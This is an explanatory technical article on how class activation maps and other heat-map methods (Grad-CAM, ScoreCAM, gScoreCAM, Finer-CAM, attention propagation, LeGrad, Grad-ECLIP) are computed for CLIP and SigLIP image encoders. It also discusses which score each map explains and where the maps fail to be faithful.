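# Class activation maps for contrastive vision-language models: what they show about which image regions drive a prediction, and where they fail

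## Contrastive image encoders and the questions a heat map is asked to answer

A contrastive image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, the image vector. It is trained together with a text encoder, which does the same for text, so that a picture and its caption get vectors that are close together. OpenAI introduced the best-known example, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). SigLIP followed in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), and its vectors have between 768 and 1,152 numbers, depending on the model's size. People use these encoders to sort and search images and as parts of larger systems. According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), CLIP-type encoders are the most common visual component in models that take in pictures and write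 text about them, and many later models use SigLIP.

A class activation map is one of several kinds of heat map that researchers lay over an image to show which parts of it drove a model's output. To judge a map, readers need to know exactly which number it is supposed to explain. For a contrastive encoder, that number follows directly from how the encoder learns.

### Training and classification

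CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. At each step, the training program takes a batch of N pairs, computes N image vectors and N text vectors, and compares every image with every text. The comparison is the cosine similarity

s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖),

where v is the image vector, t is the text vector and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. It depends only on the angle between the two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. This is the similarity score, the output that a heat map for a contrastive encoder explains.

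Only N of the N × N scores in a batch belong to true pairs. CLIP's loss function treats each image as a multiple-choice problem, where the correct answer is its own text among the N in the batch, and does the same for each text. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher than the rest. Nobody labels the objects in the images or marks their locations. If a caption mentions a dog, the encoder can find the match through the dog, the lawn that dogs tend to stand on, or the word "dog" on a sign, and the loss falls in each case.

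SigLIP replaces the multiple choice with a separate yes-or-no decision for every pair. In the notation of *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), each pair adds −log σ(z(τs + b)) to the loss. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, z is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and τ and b are a learned scale and offset.

Once trained, such a model can classify pictures into categories that nobody defined beforehand, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder embeds the prompts (turns them into vectors), the image encoder embeds the picture, and the program takes the cosine between the picture and each prompt. In CLIP it then multiplies each cosine by the logit scale τ and applies the softmax function, which converts the results into probabilities that add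 up to one:

p_k = exp(τ s_k) / Σ_j exp(τ s_j).

The logit scale is a single learned number. CLIP's training started it at 1/0.07, or about 14, and capped it at 100. With invented but realistic scores and a scale of 100, three prompts might come out like this:

| Prompt | Similarity score | Score × 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 87.9% |
| a photo of a wolf | 0.25 | 25 | 11.9% |
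| a photo of a bicycle | 0.21 | 21 | 0.2% |

Without the scale, the same three cosines would give 34%, 34% and 32%. The scale turns a gap of 0.02 between "dog" and "wolf" into odds of more than seven to one. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so subtracting 0.05 from all three scores would not change them.

The probability of "dog" therefore depends on the user's other prompts, but its similarity score does not. As *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out, SigLIP's loss instead gives each prompt its own yes-or-no probability, and these need not add up to one across classes.

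### From a grid to a single vector

Image encoders come in two kinds. A convolutional encoder passes small filters over the picture in successive layers, each of which produces a stack of grids called channels. A channel records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. In *gScoreCAM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) count 3,072 channels in the last convolutional layer of one of CLIP's larger convolutional encoders.

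A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into squares and carries one vector, a patch token, for each square. Its layers update the tokens by attention: each token takes in a weighted average of information from the others, with larger weights for tokens that match it better. CLIP's transformers carry one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no square and gathers information from the patches in each layer. After the last layer, CLIP makes the image vector from the class token alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Grad-ECLIP* that the patch tokens that come out of that layer play no part in the score. A patch therefore affects the score only through the information the class token has already taken from it.

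CLIP's convolutional encoders and SigLIP's transformers use attention pooling for this final step. Attention pooling compares a query vector with the features at every position, converts the comparisons into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the features. After further processing, this sum becomes the image vector. SigLIP learns its query during training and applies it after the last transformer layer.

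However an encoder pools its features, it outputs a single vector with no spatial map. Pham and colleagues argue that this pooling also discards information about which attribute belongs to which object. They cite an earlier finding that CLIP matches a picture of an eggplant and a lemon to "a purple lemon" rather than "a yellow lemon". Finding out which part of the picture mattered requires either going back to an earlier layer that still has positions or changing the picture and measuring how the score changes.

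### Four questions about one picture

A heat map overlays importance values on an image, usually in colours from blue to red. The meaning of "importance" depends on the method, and it is easy to infer more from the colours than the method supports. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), for example, the maps show the size of the gradient of the similarity score at each pixel, which is how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. The maps for five models were spread widely on four richly described pictures, and the paper concludes that all five models treat several regions as relevant evidence for the match. They may do so, but sensitivity to a tiny change in a pixel is not the same as evidence, since a region can matter a great deal to the score even if slight changes in its colours barely affect the score.

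Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers do not agree on what such maps are for. A person might want at least four things from one.

The simplest task for a heat map is to find what the prompt names. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that maps for CLIP often highlighted the background instead of the object. They treated this as a defect of explainability and changed the attention layers and features used to make the map. They measured success mainly by overlap with a human-drawn outline of the object, which improved by an average of 22 to 36 percentage points, depending on the encoder. The new maps are better at finding objects, but it is much less clear that they are better at explaining scores. If CLIP's score for "boat" depends heavily on the water,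 a map that highlights the water is correct, but it will do worse on the overlap measure. Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection to maps that compare each patch with the prompt, since a patch can match the prompt well even if the model did not use it in the final prediction.

Someone else may want to know which regions the similarity score depends on, meaning which regions would change the score if they were different. These regions can be far from the named object, and one reason is the cosine formula. Suppose a cluttered table behind a dog adds to the image vector in directions unrelated to dogs. The vector gets longer and its angle to the "dog" prompt widens, so the score for "dog" falls.

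Often, though, people want to know why the model chose one prompt over another. In the dog and wolf example, hiding the animal's body might lower both scores by 0.05, while hiding its collar might lower only the "dog" score, by 0.03. Hiding the body has the larger effect on the "dog" score but leaves "dog" ahead of "wolf" by 0.02, as before. Hiding the collar changes the scores to 0.24 for "dog" and 0.25 for "wolf", and the model now gives "wolf" 72% and "dog" 27%. A perfectly accurate map for "dog" would rank the body first, which would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the answer was not "wolf". Elisha and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary image classifiers, between "Why A?" and "Why A and not B?". They note that the usual masking tests follow the score of a single class and so cannot check an answer to the second question.

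*Beyond Mean Foils* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the image region that matters most to a target class in CLIP matters even more to another class. The study used nearly 30,000 photographs and two CLIP transformers. Its method groups an image's patches into eight regions, blocks the model's attention to each in turn and picks the region that lowers the target's score most when blocked. The researchers then kept only the cases that looked sound, meaning that at least half of the chosen region lay inside boxes around the target object and that blocking it lowered the target's score more than it lowered competing classes' scores on average. In 41% to 65% of these cases, some other class's score fell even more than the target's. Other objects in the photograph explain little of this, because the failure rate was still 40% to 64% after the researchers excluded every competing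 class that annotators had marked as present.

The test is strict because it compares the target with the competing class whose score fell the most, out of 79 competitors on one dataset and 19 on the other. Some of the failures are also narrow. Counting only cases where a competitor loses at least half a unit more than the target, after scaling, lowers the failure rate to about 36% on the first dataset and to between 12% and 14% on the second. The competitor that lost the most may not have been close to winning, so these figures do not measure how often a region decided the classification. They do show that a region can lie on the right object and raise the right class's score while raising a wrong class's score more.

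Finally, people want a heat map to explain what the model did with a region, but it reveals little about that. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, drawn from an ordinary classifier. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", and both could be accurate about where the relevant pixels are. CLIP's purple lemon raises the same difficulty. A map for that prompt might well highlight both the lemon and the eggplant without showing that the model had assigned the colour to the wrong object.

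### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms for judging a heat map, plausibility and faithfulness, come from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A heat map contains no account of reasoning, so its faithfulness is how well it matches what the output depends on, and its plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to see highlighted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions.

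An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human opinions of an explanation or human-made labels. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, since if they understood the model that well they would not need one. Labels record what the model should have done, but explanations are often most useful when the model is wrong. By this standard, a heat map's overlap with a human-drawn outline measures plausibility, even when a paper reports it as explainability.

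Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which one can test by erasing those parts. They also identify, but do not endorse, an assumption behind such maps that each part contributes independently of the rest. This cannot be strictly true for a contrastive encoder, because attention mixes the patches and cosine similarity divides by the embedding's length, which makes each region's effect depend on everything else in the picture. A single array of values cannot represent these interactions, so the map necessarily loses some accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that interpretations in general are imperfect, and propose judging whether a map is faithful enough for its purpose, given the model and the kind of input.

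Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that CLIP classifies an apple bearing a paper label that reads "iPod" as an iPod. A user wants to know whether the encoder responded to the word or to the fruit. A map for the prompt "iPod" that highlighted only the label would not settle this, because it would describe the score for "iPod" and not the choice between "iPod" and "apple". Even a faithful map of that choice would not show whether the encoder had read the letters or had reacted to a small pale rectangle, which is roughly what an iPod looks like.

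## How class activation maps are computed for convolutional encoders

A convolutional encoder keeps track of position up to its last convolutional layer, and most class activation maps start from there. The map gives each of that layer's channels a single weight for the chosen class or prompt and adds up the weighted grids:

L(i, j) = Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j),

where A_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k in row i and column j, and α_k is that channel's weight. In a review of 57 papers, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, note that most methods share this form and differ in how they choose the weights, which layer they use and how they evaluate the result.

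### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the method for ordinary image classifiers with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each channel over all its Z cells, a step called global average pooling. One linear layer then multiplies each average by a learned weight w_k for the class and adds the results to get the class score:

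S = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j).

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same score is also

S = (1/Z) Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) ].

The part in square brackets is the class activation map, which reuses the class weights as channel weights. Zhou and colleagues set the layer's constant term to zero, so the average of the map's cells is exactly the class score. The map therefore breaks the score down completely by position, at least at this layer. In their photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the rounded top, and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

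Many networks do not end this way. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of three well-known classifiers and retrain them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

CLIP's convolutional encoders are ResNets (a common family of convolutional networks), but Chen and colleagues point out that they lack global average pooling followed by a classification layer, so the original method does not apply. The text vector cannot replace the class weights, even though the cosine multiplies it entry by entry with the image vector, because the image vector's entries are not channel averages. Attention pooling mixes the channels and gives some positions more weight than others, by amounts that vary from picture to picture. The cosine then divides by the vector's length, so there is no fixed list of channel weights. Retraining CLIP with simpler final layers would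 produce maps of a different model.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, solved this problem by taking the weights from gradients, which exist for any ending that a program can differentiate. Applied to a CLIP ResNet, the method has six steps:

1. Choose the number to explain, such as the similarity score s between the picture and "a photo of an apple". Run the picture through the encoder and store the channels of the last convolutional layer.
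2. Work backwards from s to that layer (backpropagation). This gives a gradient ∂s/∂A_k(i, j) for every cell of every channel, which is how fast s would change if that activation changed slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each channel's cells to get its weight: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂s/∂A_k(i, j).
4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set all negative cells to zero, an operation known as ReLU.
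6. Rescale the values so that the largest is 1, enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and colour it.

The CLIP encoder that Chen and colleagues studied most has 3,072 channels of 12 × 12 cells to combine. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend using the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to the most meaningful patterns while still recording position. As they moved to earlier layers of an ordinary classifier, the maps located the object less and less accurately. If a network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, every gradient within a channel equals w_k/Z, and Grad-CAM reproduces the original map up to a constant factor.

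A case with two channels of 2 × 2 cells shows the arithmetic. Suppose the gradients for channel 1 are [[0.8, 0.4], [0.4, 0.4]], where the first inner bracket is the top row. Their average is 0.5. Suppose the gradients for channel 2 average −0.2. With activations of [[4, 0], [0, 0]] in channel 1 and [[1, 0], [0, 3]] in channel 2, the weighted sum is

0.5 × [[4, 0], [0, 0]] − 0.2 × [[1, 0], [0, 3]] = [[1.8, 0], [0, −0.6]].

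ReLU turns this into [[1.8, 0], [0, 0]], and rescaling gives [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The finished map is red in the top left corner and blue everywhere else.

Channel 1 contributed 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the top left cell, although the gradient in that cell was 0.8. HiResCAM avoids this mismatch by multiplying each activation by its own gradient. LayerCAM also works cell by cell, but uses only the positive gradients. Grad-CAM++ keeps one weight per channel and computes it from a weighted average of positive gradients. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes Grad-CAM++ as practically equivalent to Grad-CAM with positive gradients only.

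### What ReLU and rescaling remove

Before ReLU, the bottom right cell of the example had a value of −0.6, so what the encoder found there lowered the prompt's score. ReLU changes this value to 0, the same as the two cells that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other objects. When they left ReLU out, the error rate for locating objects with an ordinary classifier rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

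ReLU is well suited to finding objects but poorly suited to explaining a score, because evidence against a prompt affects the score as much as evidence for it. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) makes a similar point, suggesting that the original explanation is the map before ReLU. In the picture of the apple labelled "iPod", the label may well lower the score for "apple", and a user who wants to know why CLIP got the picture wrong would want to see that. A standard Grad-CAM map for "apple" would colour the label the same blue as an irrelevant patch of wall.

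To recover the negative part, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and apply ReLU as before. The resulting map is meant to highlight regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the class. In the example, the reversed map is [[−1.8, 0], [0, 0.6]], and ReLU keeps only the bottom right cell. If a program rescales the two maps separately, the 0.6 against the prompt will look as strong as the 1.8 in its favour.

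ReLU discards a lot of negative evidence when Grad-CAM is applied to CLIP. Chen and colleagues examined Grad-CAM on 4,000 random samples and found that about 47% of the channel weights were negative. The average map was negative everywhere before ReLU.

The cosine may be part of the reason. An ordinary class score can keep growing as a network finds more evidence, but a cosine does not change when the image vector v merely gets longer. It follows that

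Σ_i v_i ∂s/∂v_i = 0

for every picture and every prompt. In other words, if each entry of the image vector gets credit equal to its value times its gradient, the positive and negative credits cancel exactly. This balance need not hold exactly further back, at the convolutional channels, but it suggests that negative weights are a normal result of how CLIP computes scores. It also means that a map for CLIP lacks the simple accounting of the original method, where the cells average to the score.

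If a map is negative everywhere, ReLU leaves it blank. Skipping ReLU and rescaling the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 is no better, because the region that counted least against the prompt would appear in bright red. For example, cells of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9 would become 1, 0.5 and 0.

Rescaling also hides how strong the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat very slightly, so that an ordinary classifier labeled it an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" (the dog's breed) fell to about 10⁻²⁰ and that of "tiger cat" to below 10⁻¹⁶. Grad-CAM still produced clear maps of the dog and the cat for those two classes. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also shows that a clear map for a class doesn't mean the model gave that class a high probability.

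Likewise, the prompts "iPod", "apple" and "library" can each get a map with a bright red peak, whatever their similarity scores. The height of the peak before rescaling carries some information, and Selvaraju and colleagues used it in another experiment to reject classes that were not in the picture. Anyone comparing maps for several prompts should therefore put them on one colour scale and print the scores next to them.

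### Weights from masked images

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which may be quite different from a channel's overall contribution. For example, in *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested three channels of an ordinary classifier by showing the network only the part of the picture that each one highlighted. The channel with the largest Grad-CAM weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the class score the least.

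ScoreCAM computes a weight for each channel without using gradients. It enlarges the channel to the size of the image, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where the channel is active stay visible. It then runs the network on this masked image and subtracts the score of a blank image from the result. After doing this for every channel, it applies a softmax across the channels to turn the results into weights. The subtraction doesn't change the weights, because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. The map is the sum of the channels, each multiplied by its weight.

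A ScoreCAM map for CLIP has no negative cells, even before the final ReLU, because the softmax gives only positive weights and CLIP's last convolutional layer ends in a ReLU, so its activations are never negative. A channel whose region lowers the score gets a smaller positive weight. ScoreCAM therefore leaves out evidence against the prompt, whereas Grad-CAM users can still look for it in the map before the final ReLU.

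The softmax also makes the weights sensitive to the scale of the scores, as it did the probabilities of "dog", "wolf" and "bicycle". Without CLIP's logit scale, cosines that differ by a few hundredths produce nearly equal weights, so the map is close to a plain average of the channels. Multiplying the cosines by a scale of 100 can make one channel dominate the map.

ScoreCAM's main practical drawback is that it needs a run of the encoder for every channel. Chen and colleagues designed gScoreCAM to reduce this cost for CLIP:

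1. Run the picture and the prompt through CLIP once and store the 3,072 channels.
2. Backpropagate from the similarity score and average the gradients in each channel, as in Grad-CAM.
3. Rank the channels by this average and keep the top 300.
4. Use each of the 300 as a mask and compute the similarity score of the masked picture with the prompt.
5. Add up the 300 channels, with weights based on these scores.

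The gradients decide only which channels take part. Chen and colleagues timed the methods on a single graphics card:

| Method | Source of the weights | Negative weights | Forward passes | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Averaged gradients | About 47% | 1 | 0.21 |
| ScoreCAM | Scores of masked pictures, all channels | None | 3,073 | 55.75 |
| gScoreCAM | Scores of masked pictures, top 300 channels | None | 301 | 7.40 |

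It is less clear how much the ranking contributes. On COCO, a set of photographs that mostly show several objects, gScoreCAM located 20.83% of objects with the top 300 channels and 18.55% with 300 channels picked at random. Chen and colleagues also found that maps became noisier as they added more channels, which they treat as a reason to use few. But the 2,772 channels that gScoreCAM drops still feed into CLIP's score, so a map without them may show the object more clearly while explaining less of the score.

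### Which number the map explains

All these methods start from a single number, and the choice of number can change the map completely. In the earlier example of the dog and the wolf, suppose that the maps exactly match how much each score fell with the body or the collar hidden:

| Number explained | Body | Collar |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "dog" | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Score for "wolf" | 0.05 | 0 |
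| "Dog" score minus "wolf" score | 0 | 0.03 |

The body has the highest value for the "dog" score but drops out of the difference, which leaves only the collar.

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences. It backpropagates from the target's score minus γ times the score of a similar class, and averages the result over the three most similar classes. The factor γ sets the strength of the comparison and is 0.6 by default. Because gradients are additive, each channel's weight is its weight for the target minus γ times its weight for the similar class.

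The subtraction has to come before ReLU. A cell with a value of −0.6 for "dog" and −1.0 for "wolf" counts against both but favours "dog" over "wolf" by 0.4. After ReLU, the cell is zero in both maps, so subtracting them would lose this difference.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on classifiers they trained on top of CLIP's image encoder. In bird photographs, they hid the 5% of pixels with the highest map values and measured how much more the classifier's confidence fell for the correct species than for its closest rival. The gap was 0.192 with their method and 0.174 with Grad-CAM. This is a modest improvement, and the measure closely matches what the method is built to find. In an example with CLIP itself, the prompt "red epaulets" (a bird's red shoulder patches) produced only a weak map on its own, but comparing it with "bird" highlighted the patches clearly.

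A softmax probability makes a comparison of this kind automatically. Cai proved that the Grad-CAM map for a class's probability, before ReLU, is a weighted sum of differences between the maps for single scores. With CLIP's logit scale τ included, the map for the probability p_c of prompt c is

τ p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (M_c − M_k),

where M_k is the map for the similarity score of prompt k. Each rival counts in proportion to its own probability. With the probabilities from the earlier example (87.9% for "dog", 11.9% for "wolf" and 0.2% for "bicycle"), this comes to about

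10.5 (M_dog − M_wolf) + 0.2 (M_dog − M_bicycle).

The map for the probability of "dog" therefore almost entirely reflects the contrast between "dog" and "wolf". If the user deletes the "wolf" prompt, the map contrasts "dog" with "bicycle" instead and will probably highlight the dog's body again, even though the image, the encoder and the similarity score for "dog" are unchanged. Deleting a prompt does not change the map with SigLIP, because each prompt's probability depends only on its own score. The gradients of that probability and that score differ only by a positive factor, which rescaling removes, so both give the same map.

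In *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) used the softmax to get better object outlines from one of CLIP's transformers. Maps for single scores had a 49.4% overlap with the true outlines. The overlap rose to 53.3% with maps for probabilities over the dataset's 20 classes, and to 58.6% when they added prompts for common backgrounds. The gain was largest, at 22.8 percentage points, for boats, which the single-score maps tended to confuse with water.

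The new map subtracts what "boat" shares with the background prompts, so CLIP may still rely on the water as much as before. Lin and colleagues also computed the scores from the average of the patch tokens instead of the class token, so their best maps explain a score that CLIP does not normally produce. This change accounts for a large part of their results, since the overlap was only 43.8% with the class token.

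For ordinary classifiers, there is a strong argument for explaining probabilities rather than class scores. Lerma and Lucas point out that adding the same amount to every class score, even an amount that depends on the image, leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can drastically change the maps for single scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a classifier altered so that all its scores depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. The single-score maps were badly distorted, while the probabilities and their maps stayed the same.

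The argument is weaker for CLIP. People use its similarity scores directly, for instance to rank pictures in a search, and adding the same amount to all of one picture's scores would change that ranking. The shift would also affect CLIP's training loss, because training compares each text with every picture in the batch. An ordinary classifier's training compares only the classes for one picture, so nothing in it discourages the shift.

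The probability map fades when a model is almost certain, because every p_k in the sum is then close to zero. In Cai's example, an ordinary classifier identified an axolotl (a kind of salamander) with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability map failed to highlight the animal. Rescaling would restore the map in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can be larger than values this small. CLIP is less likely to reach such a high probability, because with a logit scale of 100, its two highest similarity scores would have to differ by about 0.35.

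Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities but suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with single scores because of this fading. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that class activation methods tended to perform better when explaining probabilities. As a compromise, Cai explains the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the class's probability, which keeps the comparison with other classes and prevents the map from fading.

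For CLIP, the score to explain depends on how the model is used. If a search for "iPod" returns a photo of an apple labelled "iPod", the score to explain is the similarity score for "iPod", because the search ranked pictures by that score alone. If CLIP had to choose between "iPod" and "apple" for that photo, the value to explain is the difference between the two similarity scores.

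## How heat maps are computed for transformer encoders

The patch tokens in CLIP's vision transformers retain spatial information, but CLIP does not use the last layer's patch tokens to compute its score. To draw a heat map, researchers either go back to a point where the class token still attends to the patch tokens, or use the final patch tokens that CLIP discards. Both approaches can produce clear heat maps, but not all of these maps reflect CLIP's own score.

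### Grad-CAM on an earlier block

Each block of a transformer has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Each adds its output to the tokens it received.

Grad-CAM needs channels, and the entries of the token vectors can play that part. The k-th entry of every patch token, laid out in image order, forms a grid. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, write the weights and the map as

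w_k = (1/n) Σ_i ∂s/∂z_ik and L_i = ReLU((1/d) Σ_k w_k z_ik),

where z_ik is the k-th entry of token i, n is the number of patches and d is the number of entries.

A map computed from gradients at the patch tokens is blank in CLIP's last block, because changing a patch token there has no effect on the class token or the score, so every gradient is zero. The map has to come from an earlier block, and researchers disagree about which one. Zhao and colleagues use the second-to-last. Bousselham and colleagues tested the blocks of a twelve-block model and chose the eighth because it gave the best results, which makes the choice of block a setting that the user tunes.

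Grad-CAM still has problems when it is applied to an earlier block. It averages gradients over positions, which does no harm if every position feeds the output in the same way, as in a network that ends in average pooling. But in a transformer, a patch's gradient depends on how strongly later tokens attend to it, so a few patches can dominate the average. The signs are also harder to interpret because token entries can be negative, unlike CLIP's last convolutional channels, and a negative weight times a negative entry adds to the map. Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted many unrelated points on CLIP's transformers and concluded that the outputs of transformer layers are unsuitable for class activation maps.

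### Comparing patches directly with the prompt

The simplest alternative needs no gradients. It treats each patch token from the last block as if it were the class token and compares it with the prompt:

m_i = cos(P z_i, t),

where t is the text vector and P is the projection that CLIP applies to the class token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, proposed this patch similarity map as a natural way to see CLIP's raw predictions.

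CLIP's training did not match patch tokens to text. In the last block, a patch influences the loss only through its key and its value. The key is compared with the class token's query to set the attention weight, and the value is the vector the class token takes in. Training adjusted the last feed-forward network and the final projection only for the class token, so they may not produce sensible results for patches.

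The resulting maps are often reversed, with background patches scoring above patches of the named object. Li and colleagues saw this in both convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP. In 2022 they attributed it to pooling. They froze the encoder, trained new projections with different pooling methods, and found that the reversal persisted with average pooling but disappeared with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature. Replacing the image encoder with one whose attention followed objects better did not help. In their 2023 paper, they instead attributed the reversal to the attention layers, which they said link patches that show different things.

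As a quick fix, the 2022 paper also suggests rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting it from 1. This usually puts the red on the object, but the subtraction doesn't correspond to anything in CLIP's computation.

The score never uses these tokens, so the reversal does not prove that CLIP relies on backgrounds. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) tested a version that compares patches with caption tokens. Deleting patches in that map's order lowered the score of OpenAI's CLIP less than deleting them at random.

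### Following attention through the layers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, trace how information could have reached the class token. Their method, attention relevance propagation, appears in later papers as GAME, CheferCAM or Bi-Modal. It uses the attention weights A(i, j), which set how much of token j's value goes into token i. A transformer computes several sets of these weights in parallel, one for each attention head, and each head handles its own slice of the vectors. For CLIP, the steps are:

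1. Run the image and the prompt through the unmodified model and store the attention weights of every layer and head.
2. Backpropagate from the similarity score s to each attention weight.
3. In each layer, multiply every weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads: Ā = mean_h ReLU(∂s/∂A_h ⊙ A_h), where ⊙ means entry by entry.
4. Start with the identity matrix, R = I, in which each token is relevant only to itself. Go through the layers from first to last and update R ← R + Ā R.
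5. Take the class token's row of R, drop the entry for the class token itself, and arrange the rest as a grid.

With two layers, the result is

R = (I + Ā₂)(I + Ā₁) = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁.

The last term covers indirect routes, such as information moving from one patch to a neighbouring patch in layer 1 and then to the class token in layer 2. The identity matrix represents the part of each token that a layer leaves unchanged.

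The method uses attention weights and their gradients and leaves the forward pass unchanged. Its rule for combining layers is a heuristic. Each Ā already includes the gradient of the final score, so the product Ā₂Ā₁ counts the effect on the score twice. The map can rank the patches, but its values do not add up to the score. The method also drops evidence against the prompt in every layer, as Grad-CAM does at the end.

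### LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP

Two newer methods use nearly the same ingredients, which is easiest to see in a single attention layer with one head. The layer's output for the class token is o = Σ_i A_i v_i, where v_i is the value of patch i and A_i is the attention weight that the class token gives it. If w = ∂s/∂o is the gradient of the score with respect to this output, then

∂s/∂A_i = w · v_i.

The gradient of the score with respect to an attention weight measures how well a patch's content matches what would raise the score. Attention relevance propagation multiplies this gradient by the attention weight, LeGrad uses the gradient alone, and Grad-ECLIP multiplies it by a softened version of the attention weight.

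LeGrad repeats this in every layer. For layer l, Bousselham and colleagues average all of the layer's tokens into one vector and take its dot product with the text vector, which gives a score s^l. They then compute

E^l_j = (1 / (h(n + 1))) Σ_h Σ_i ReLU(∂s^l/∂A^l_h(i, j)),

where the h in front is the number of heads and n + 1 counts the patches and the class token. The sum over i runs over every token that attends to patch j, not only the class token. Finally they average the maps of all the layers and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

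The layers that produce the tokens run as usual, but CLIP never outputs the scores s^l. Even in the last layer, CLIP's score comes from the class token, not an average of all the tokens. Bousselham and colleagues justify the intermediate scores by noting that large models gather information over many layers, and their results for larger models improved as they included more layers. A LeGrad map may well show where the encoder picks up information related to the prompt, but it does not explain CLIP's similarity score.

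Grad-ECLIP starts from the actual class token. Zhao and colleagues treat everything after the attention layer as roughly linear, so that the image vector becomes a sum of contributions from each layer. For images they use only the last one:

1. Backpropagate from the similarity score to the class token's attention output o, which gives one weight per entry, w_c = ∂s/∂o_c.
2. Take the dot product of the class token's query with each patch's key, and rescale these so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result λ_i.
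3. Compute H_i = ReLU(λ_i Σ_c w_c v_ic) for every patch.

This is close to a class activation map, with the entries of the value vectors as channels and an extra weight for each position. CLIP itself would use the softmax of the dot products instead of λ_i. Zhao and colleagues replaced it because the softmax gave nearly all the weight to a few patches, and the map then looked just like the raw attention. An invented example with three patches, explained for the prompt "dog", shows how much depends on this choice:

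| Patch | Query-key match | w · v_i | Gradient alone | Times λ_i | Times softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.038 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Sky | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.095 |

The dog ranks first with the gradient alone and with λ_i, but the sky ranks first with the softmax weights. Only the softmax column adds up to w · o, which is about 0.134 here, so the sky did contribute the most in this layer. About 95% of the class token's input came from the sky, and the λ_i version looks better partly because it omits this. If someone hid the sky, the softmax would spread its share over the other patches, so the softmax column is not a reliable guide to the effect of hiding a patch either.

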